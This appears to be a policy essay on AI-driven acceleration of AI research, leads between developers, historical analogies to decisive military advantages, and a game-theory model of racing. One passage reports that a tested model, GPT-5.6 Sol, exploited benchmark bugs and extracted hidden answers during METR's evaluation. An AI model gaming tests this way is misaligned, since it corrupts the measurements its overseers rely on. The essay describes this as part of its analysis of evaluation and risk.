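| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | A steep rise in six months | Anthropic alone |

### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, gives the model each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work in any given job. Nearly all the tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a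 computer can mark them. The people METR hires know no more about the project than a new freelancer would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), the latest update, adds much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Performance on tasks that a computer can check is still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. On this task, the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

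If AI were speeding up its own development, the horizon would double in less and less time instead of growing at a steady exponential rate. In January, METR (2026) found something like this. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

The last figure is uncertain. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The new set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found another problem. Thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model can move quickly from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones without improving much. The next tenfold increase, to five-hour tasks, is much harder.

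Some of the fast doublings since 2024 were in that easy range. Outside that range, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run average.

The measure barely works for the best models of 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't tell where its ability ended. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested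 in the same way. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents succeed at tasks from its own researchers, which are messier than METR's tasks. From March to October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. That is a large improvement in seven months, but two dates are not enough to show whether progress is speeding up. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

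Agents' success depends a great deal on the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's staff mostly credited people with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. But in a survey of 101 of them, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents, or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

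Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses these data to dispute the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart. Forecasters who convert index scores into METR's horizons get figures 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam says the gap is growing.

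Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which is easier to attribute to messy work.

The choice of 80% also matters. In October, success at OpenAI fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. If the same relationship holds for short tasks, a METR-style curve gives 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, close to Naam's figure. But in that case, length explains little about when agents fail, and the kind of task probably explains more. An agent that can often complete six-hour tasks but can't be trusted with half-hour ones is useful to a laboratory that can check the results, but would be much less useful to an army.

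OpenAI has also published its models' loss from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, then fell a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as further evidence of acceleration. But the data leave out the later stages of training, which produced most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Toby Ord also suspects that the pattern is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss.

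### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. In September the company said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each part. A high share doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since Claude might lead the easy projects while the difficult ones slow overall progress.

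Anthropic was more cautious about speed. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. The twofold mark mattered to Anthropic because it had promised stronger security by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. METR then read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private estimate was just under two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already reached the company's early-warning threshold.

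METR's larger study, published on 5 November, drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence on speed is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a little-known website.

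But the 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A company's models can also improve faster because it is catching up with competitors. Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that has been improving at the same rate is 7.5 points behind. If it draws level over the next year, its scores rise by 22.5 points, one and a half times as fast as before, even though the industry's pace has not changed. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

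The wider index fits a steady trend better. Epoch estimates that the best scores have risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from its own version, on which its models do better than on the original. Neither figure is close to a doubling. Both could fit METR's finding if the acceleration is mostly in models the public can't use, since METR also had scores for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

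Staff surveys are weaker evidence of faster progress than they seem. People using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's progress had only doubled, so either they were exaggerating or most of the time they saved did not lead to better models. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The size of the gain matters for the feedback calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which used a fourfold gain. A twelvefold gain would reach their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if it came with a rise of 18 index points or fewer.

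Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, and it can do such studies only when a company gives it access. Some of its critics therefore doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Still, METR's finding went further than what Anthropic had told the public in August, so METR wasn't just repeating the company's claims. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is part of the reason. The size of the effect is much less certain, and nobody has shown the same effect at other companies.

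### How far behind the followers are

The published estimates of leads are older than the estimates of speed, and most cover only models that the public can use:

- Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.
- It later put the average Chinese lag behind the United States since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.
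- The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, gave a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.
- Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

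These figures measure different things. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap, but Meta's open models were ahead of China's for part of the period, which shortens the open-weight lag. The measured gap also depends on the test. People voting on chatbot answers may not notice a difference that would be obvious in a day-long programming task, and a trailing developer can train its models to do well on popular tests.

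The Stanford figure is a gap in score, while the others are gaps in time. Dividing a score gap by the rate of progress converts it to time. If a follower is five points behind on Epoch's index and the best models gain 15 points a year, the follower is a third of a year, or four months, behind. According to Naam, five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. This follower could therefore do tasks about half as long as the leader could at 80% reliability.

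The conversion shows how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, but not how long the follower will need to close the gap, which depends on the follower's own speed. The result also changes with the leader's pace. If the leader starts gaining 30 points a year, a five-point gap converts to only two months, although the follower's model is no closer to the leader's in ability.

Unreleased models make leads harder to measure. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October. A rival that had matched the best public model in October might have been months behind the best unreleased one. Rivals may have unreleased models too, and no outsider has studied a Chinese laboratory the way METR studied Anthropic.

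### How followers catch up

Followers can learn from a leader in at least five ways:

1. **Published research** reveals which methods work. Even a bare result helps, as it did when DeepSeek followed OpenAI with a reasoning model.
2. **Open weights** give a follower a finished model to study, modify and build on.
3. **Distillation**, or training on a leader's outputs, transfers some of a model's abilities without its weights, as in the campaigns that Anthropic documented.
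4. **Hiring** brings in people who remember what their last employer tried, including the failures that nobody publishes.
5. **Theft** of a model's weights could wipe out the lead in that model overnight.

The first four usually leave the follower some distance behind. Distillation needs a model that is already available, and a published method still takes time to reproduce. Theft can close the gap completely, but only until the leader finishes its next model. The thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model at scale, and may not know how to build a successor. Faster progress makes theft more tempting, since one file then holds more of the leader's advantage. Anthropic's promise to make its models harder to steal by the time it reached its threshold therefore mattered to whether an American lead would last. If METR is right that the July models may already have reached that threshold,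 Anthropic needed the security sooner than it had announced.

AI companies evidently think that information helps their competitors. Anthropic said it tried to redact details that could speed up other developers. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. OpenAI published its pretraining loss, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, because it judged that shared safety measures justified doing so. Governments that want to know whether a company has a decisive lead therefore have to ask for evidence that might also help rivals narrow that lead.

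### What could widen the gap

Computing power is the most obvious advantage that followers can't copy. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times. Chips have long limited how large a model a company could train, and they now also limit how much AI labour it can use, however much it is willing to pay. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and each researcher got the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, up from 0.5. At that median rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would use $2.4 million worth a day, though the true cost to OpenAI is presumably lower than list prices suggest.

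Export controls may therefore matter more as agents do more of the research. When people did nearly all of it, a Chinese laboratory short of chips could at least hire more good engineers. If millions of AI agents can do research, the side with fewer chips will be able to run fewer of them. It might find ways to use its chips more efficiently, and DeepSeek's record suggests that Chinese developers are good at this.

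A company can also widen its lead by keeping its best model to itself. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, while the company's own researchers can use it to build the next one. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from their best internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They may have overestimated both gains, but the comparison suggests that they found the newer model considerably more useful. A company that holds a model back gives up revenue and loses customers to any competitor that releases a similar one, so this is easiest for a developer with rich backers or government support.

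### From a model to a changed economy

Countries and firms also differ in how much they use their models. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work, but only about a third had begun to spread it across the business. Just 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Those figures are a year old, and respondents may count a small trial as regular use. Even so, a company loses more time by waiting two years to reorganise around AI than by using a model seven months behind the best.

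Adoption is uneven even inside a leading AI company. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day, nearly ten times the median. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, little red tape and strong reasons to use them, so adoption will probably be more uneven in armies and hospitals.

Producing more code also doesn't give a company proportionally better results or a proportionally larger lead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

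### When AI does most of the research

Today's gaps opened up while people were still supplying most of the important ideas in AI research. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders through several years of rapid progress, despite a large difference in chips. Anyone who expects a permanent lead therefore has to explain what will stop followers from keeping up.

Automated research is one possible explanation, but the existing data can't show how it would affect the gap between leader and follower. Suppose a follower is seven months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year. The gap is then nearly nine points, and the leader can do tasks about three times as long as the follower can. If AI doubles the leader's pace and the follower stays seven months behind, the gap grows to 17.5 points and the leader can do tasks about 11 times as long. If the score gap stays the same instead, the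 lag halves to three and a half months. The wider score gap would support the case for a decisive advantage, while the shorter lag would weaken it.

To tell which is happening, researchers would need to measure the gap several times while AI was speeding up research at one laboratory but not yet at another. They would also need scores for both sides' internal models. METR's study provides some of this for one American company over one year.

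Extrapolations to full automation are also shaky. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The skills that models still lack, such as choosing a promising research direction or designing a useful test, are also the hardest to measure. A laboratory whose AI acquired them first might get far ahead of its rivals before any public index showed it.

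## What earlier technologies suggest

Today's AI developers are only months apart, so no one can measure the advantage a lead of years would give. Both sides therefore argue from history. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War and the atomic bomb, while his critics cite electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread.

### The Gulf War

In 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had months to dig in after it seized Kuwait. The American-led coalition bombed it for more than five weeks, then beat it on the ground in 100 hours. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition lost 292 lives and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 lives and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that technology must have made the difference, since the coalition "barely matched" Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. He credits guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and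 tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

The low end of his range for Iraqi deaths is about right, but the high end is probably double the true figure. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi soldiers died. Captured officers said air attacks had killed about 2.5% of their men, which comes to 9,000 of the 360,000 soldiers in the area. Conetta adds 8,000 to 10,500 deaths in ground fighting and, more speculatively, 3,000 to 6,000 at airfields, depots and other fixed sites. Frontline's *iraqi death toll* cites a survey for the US Air Force with a similar result, and notes some early estimates reached 100,000.

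Aschenbrenner is wrong about the troop numbers. American commanders expected to face 540,000 Iraqis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates*. But Iraqi units had arrived at about two-thirds of their official strength, and Conetta thinks 150,000 men then deserted. That left roughly 200,000 to face a coalition of 795,000, many of whom never fought on the ground.

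Troop numbers don't explain the result either. Biddle (1996) points out in *Victory Misunderstood* that the Iraqis matched or outnumbered their attackers in several of the hardest battles. In one of them, 73 Easting, Captain H. R. McMaster led nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles that hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Iraqi fire killed one American in the whole battle.

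Biddle thinks the coalition's technology had such an extreme effect because the Iraqis made so many mistakes. Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible for thousands of metres across the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The Guard's outposts also failed to warn of the attack, so many crews were probably in air-raid shelters when it began. A tank properly dug in below ground level would have been hard to find with the new sights and hard to destroy with the new guns.

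Some of Biddle's evidence comes from the US Marines, who lost fewer tanks than the Army even though most of theirs dated from the 1960s and lacked the new sights and guns. At an Army training centre in California, a skilled team playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beats American units that have better ones. But poor Iraqi soldiering can't be the whole explanation, because Israel also fought armies much less skilled than its own in 1967 and lost soldiers at more than ten times the coalition's rate. The political scientist John Mueller gives technology less credit than Biddle does. His paper *The Perfect Enemy* concludes that the war mainly showed how easy it is to overrun an army that lacks effective defences, planning, morale or leadership.

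Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons. If Biddle is right that each multiplies the effect of the other, this would help the leader a great deal. But a rival whose AI was a year behind could also use it to check its own defences, and any AI trained on army manuals would recommend basic precautions such as digging in tanks.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A more recent war shows how hard it can be to turn military superiority into control. In 2026 American forces killed Iran's supreme leader and wrecked much of its military, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the US government had tacitly admitted by June that it could not reopen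 the strait by force without unacceptable losses.

### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing in history to a decisive weapon in the hands of one state. It lasted from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. For most of that time the arsenal was tiny, growing from about 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The United States stored the bombs in parts, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble one. In early 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico and too far to reach Soviet cities without foreign airfields.

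The atomic bomb helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. Its value to the United States after the war is harder to judge. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal beat the blockade. The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from seizing West Berlin or invading Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would otherwise have tried.

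America's nuclear monopoly did not bring control over its rivals, partly because the bombs probably could not have won a war on their own. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. It expected 2.7 million deaths but did not think the attack alone would make the Soviet Union surrender. The other reason is that Truman did not try to use the monopoly to gain control. Ferguson calls this self-restraint a striking feature of the period and sees much less of it in Washington today. The case shows that a monopoly doesn't automatically give a state control over its rivals, though a more ruthless government with thousands of bombs might have come closer to it.

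Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson. He says the United States has already used a lead in the way he proposes for AI, when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs, and he calls this the only approach shown to work. The dates don't really support him. The main American offer during the nuclear monopoly was the Baruch Plan, which failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped write it. Ferguson thinks the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up.

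Spies helped end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as someone who stole an AI model would still need chips to run it.

An atomic bomb, however, cannot help design the next one. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects from AI, a four-year monopoly would bring 40 years' worth of ordinary progress. The American nuclear monopoly was a weak test of his prediction because American military technology kept improving at roughly its usual pace while the Soviet Union caught up.

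### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) object that people too often compare AI with a single weapon. They class it with steam, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has varied uses across many industries, and brings most of its benefits only after people adapt other things to it. For example, replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. Most of the gain came when factories gave each machine its own motor.

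Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, developed the economic side of the argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies, and that inventing them first or dominating a new industry has mattered less. He tests this on three periods:

- **Britain from the late eighteenth century.** Many historians stress the growth of its cotton industry. Ding credits the spread of machinery through many trades, which depended on a large supply of practical mechanics.
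- **The United States and Germany before 1914.** Germany was ahead in chemistry and much of science. The United States made wider use of machine tools and standard parts, trained more ordinary engineers, and became the largest economy.
- **Japan and the United States in the late twentieth century.** Japan took over much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But computers spread further through the American economy, and Japan never caught up.

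If AI follows this pattern, a government should worry less about who builds the best model and more about how many firms have people who can put a good one to use. But the theory is based on only three main cases, and each has other possible explanations. For example, the United States had more land, people and raw materials than Germany, and Japan had a financial crash in the 1990s.

AI could also break the pattern by doing the engineers' work. In Ding's theory, countries with many trained people have an advantage because somebody has to adapt the technology to each factory and office. If AGI could do this, the country that invented it could run millions of copies to do the adapting. Having the best AI and the most chips to run it would then matter more, at least for work that doesn't require robots.

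### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe looked at military power separately, because an army might adopt a technology much faster than an economy does. They found that military adoption took decades. The British navy had radio in 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because captains were used to being in sole command at sea and didn't want orders from land.

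The benefits also came from many uses, such as searchlights, telephones, code-breaking and central control of a ship's guns. Some of the largest were in industry. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, and this shift made mass production easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories could make 30,000 a year.

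People at the time expected something more dramatic. Magazines predicted rays that would destroy armies and blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and foresaw much of this change, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Today's forecasts of AI weapons could be just as wrong, and could easily miss what turns out to matter most.

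Ding and Dafoe disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to even out military power because private companies sell them to everybody. Their main example is Russia. The Russian military trained electrical scientists, was the country's largest buyer of electricity, and jammed Japanese radio in 1904, in the first use of electronic warfare. But Russia had no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could learn its marching orders from its radio messages. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

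Ding and Dafoe then check whether Russia was simply bad at new technology. It had 18 modern submarines before the war, some as good as any in the world, so they conclude that its weak electrical industry was the problem. The check is reasonable but imperfect, since the submarines depended on imported German engines. They also accept that one case can't establish a general rule.

If their study is right, countries that fall behind don't necessarily catch up, which supports the idea of a lasting advantage. But the advantage goes to the country with the broadest industry and the most engineers, which may not be the one that makes the breakthrough.

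Ding and Dafoe also predict that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until about the 2050s. That looked more plausible in 2021 than it does now. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon said that it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with software that included Anthropic's Claude. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's part. Early uses don't refute the prediction, because electricity also had military uses well before its largest effects. The French, for example, were already using electric searchlights in 1870. But Ding and Dafoe attribute electricity's delays to the need to train people and reorganise institutions, and AI might shorten the training even if military leaders resisted reorganisation as much as ever.

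### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is probably the best historical argument for a decisive advantage, because it gave a few countries power over most of the world for generations. The historian Daniel Headrick writes in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, British steamships went up Chinese rivers and helped force the Qing Empire to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and gunboats killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50.

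Industry was only one of the causes. Britain had begun to conquer India in the 1750s, before it had many factories, and local allies and divisions among its opponents mattered there and elsewhere. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 with the help of imported rifles. But Europeans probably could not have taken so much of Africa so quickly without steamships, modern guns and quinine. A large enough technological gap can clearly let one society rule another, and such a gap can last for a century.

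Britain industrialised first but did not gain the same power over other industrial countries. It tried to keep its methods to itself, banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater evaded the emigration ban in 1789 and sailed to America, having memorised the design of cotton-spinning machines. He soon helped build the country's first successful cotton mill. The American economy became larger than Britain's around the 1870s, and Germany was making more steel than Britain by the 1890s.

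In the early nineteenth century, Britain was roughly 30 years ahead of its neighbours industrially and still couldn't dictate to France. This counts against Kokotajlo's argument, which assumes that a lead of about that length would have been decisive in the Industrial Revolution. Britain might have tried harder if it had wanted to conquer Europe, but the countries it did dominate were much further behind, and many had no modern industry at all.

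China today is much more like Germany in 1890 than Sudan in 1898. It has nuclear weapons, modern industry, and AI models that have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast as usual, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress, which is too little for a victory as one-sided as Omdurman. The leader would gain that kind of advantage only if progress became far faster than that, or if China could no longer follow.

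### Misjudging rivals

A government that decides to race also has to judge how far along its rival is. American officials have greatly overestimated rivals' progress in some cases and greatly underestimated it in others.

| Subject | What American officials expected | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Germany might be ahead | Germany had no serious programme to build one |
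| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most likely by mid-1953 | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1961 | Hundreds, in some forecasts | About four ready to launch |
| Iraqi troops facing the ground attack, 1991 | 540,000 | About 200,000 |

The third row is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

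American leaders had largely imagined the missile race, but their mistake helped to start a real one. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

A race does not always stop when one side learns that its rival is far behind. By late 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. Some false alarms are less harmful. Ding and Dafoe recount that in the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German "death ray", asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He doubted that it would work and turned instead to detecting aircraft by radio, which led to radar.

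The missile gap shows that a rival's boasts and the estimates of people who want a bigger budget are poor evidence. It doesn't show that fears about China's AI are exaggerated, because American intelligence has underestimated a rival too. Three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American intelligence was still predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953. AI may also be harder to assess than missiles, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how good the model inside is or what people are using it for.

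### Which cases count?

People can get almost any answer from history by choosing the right case. The Gulf War is famous because it was so one-sided, so it is bound to make technology look decisive. Wars that the better-equipped side lost or abandoned, such as Vietnam, would give the opposite impression. Even specialists have favoured certain cases. Ding and Dafoe mention a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that left out electricity. They in turn chose electricity partly because people often compare AI with it, which doesn't show that the comparison is accurate.

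A fairer method would be to list the large technological leads first and then check how each ended. But every lead would count as a failure by Bostrom's standard, because no state has ever ruled the world. The record would look the same whether a decisive strategic advantage were impossible or just needed a technology that nobody had yet invented. History is therefore much better evidence of how leads have usually faded than of whether there can be exceptions.

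### Technology that improves itself

Some earlier technologies contributed to their own development, although proponents of a decisive advantage say that AI is the exception because no earlier technology could improve itself. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which supplied fuel for more steam engines. Machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. But people still had to come up with most of the improvements, and the supply of engineers was limited. Fully automated AI research would remove that limit, and nothing in the historical record shows what would happen next.

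The reply works best against Ding's argument and the electricity case, where progress was slow because people had to learn new skills and redesign their factories. It also makes the four years of nuclear monopoly less reassuring, since rivals might not have four years to catch up with a self-improving technology.

This argument has less force against the cases in which something other than a shortage of engineers held the leader back. Slater and Fuchs carried secrets abroad, and faster invention would have made those secrets more valuable to steal. Truman had a nuclear monopoly and chose not to threaten war with it. Iran needed only mines, drones and threats to keep the Strait of Hormuz closed to a far stronger navy. A superintelligence might help a leader with each of these problems, for example by improving security or clearing mines, but speeding up AI research would not solve them by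 itself.

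## Whether racing serves the state that races

If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, every powerful state has a reason to want it first. But racing serves a state only if it improves the state's chance of winning by enough to outweigh the extra danger, and a larger prize also gives rivals more reason to race in response. Game theory can show which of these chances and dangers matter most, but not how large they are.

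### RAND's model of the decision

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, imagine two identical countries that are both developing AGI. Each chooses a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four numbers decide how well they do:

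- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value of being second, which is still positive because the second country can adopt AGI too.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates, for example through loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.
- *x* is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy beats one that accelerates. It is less than a half.

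If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a baseline country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. Because being first is worth 60 more than being second, that increase is worth 12. The table shows what happens if the shared cost is a little below 12 or well above it.

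| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 72 for that country, 48 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 50 each |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 60 each instead of the 70 they would have had if neither did. With a cost of 20, each prefers the baseline as long as the other sticks to it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

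The paper summarises its result as countries tending to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks, but under its formula they have less reason to accelerate than this implies. In the example, being first is worth 60 more than being second, yet a shared loss of just over 12 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gains a country at most half the gap in value between first and second place, because it already had an even chance of winning.

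In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too. This is because the model assumes that the first country to accelerate creates all of the shared danger, so the second adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. It matters a great deal because advocates of racing often argue that a state has no choice once its rival has started.

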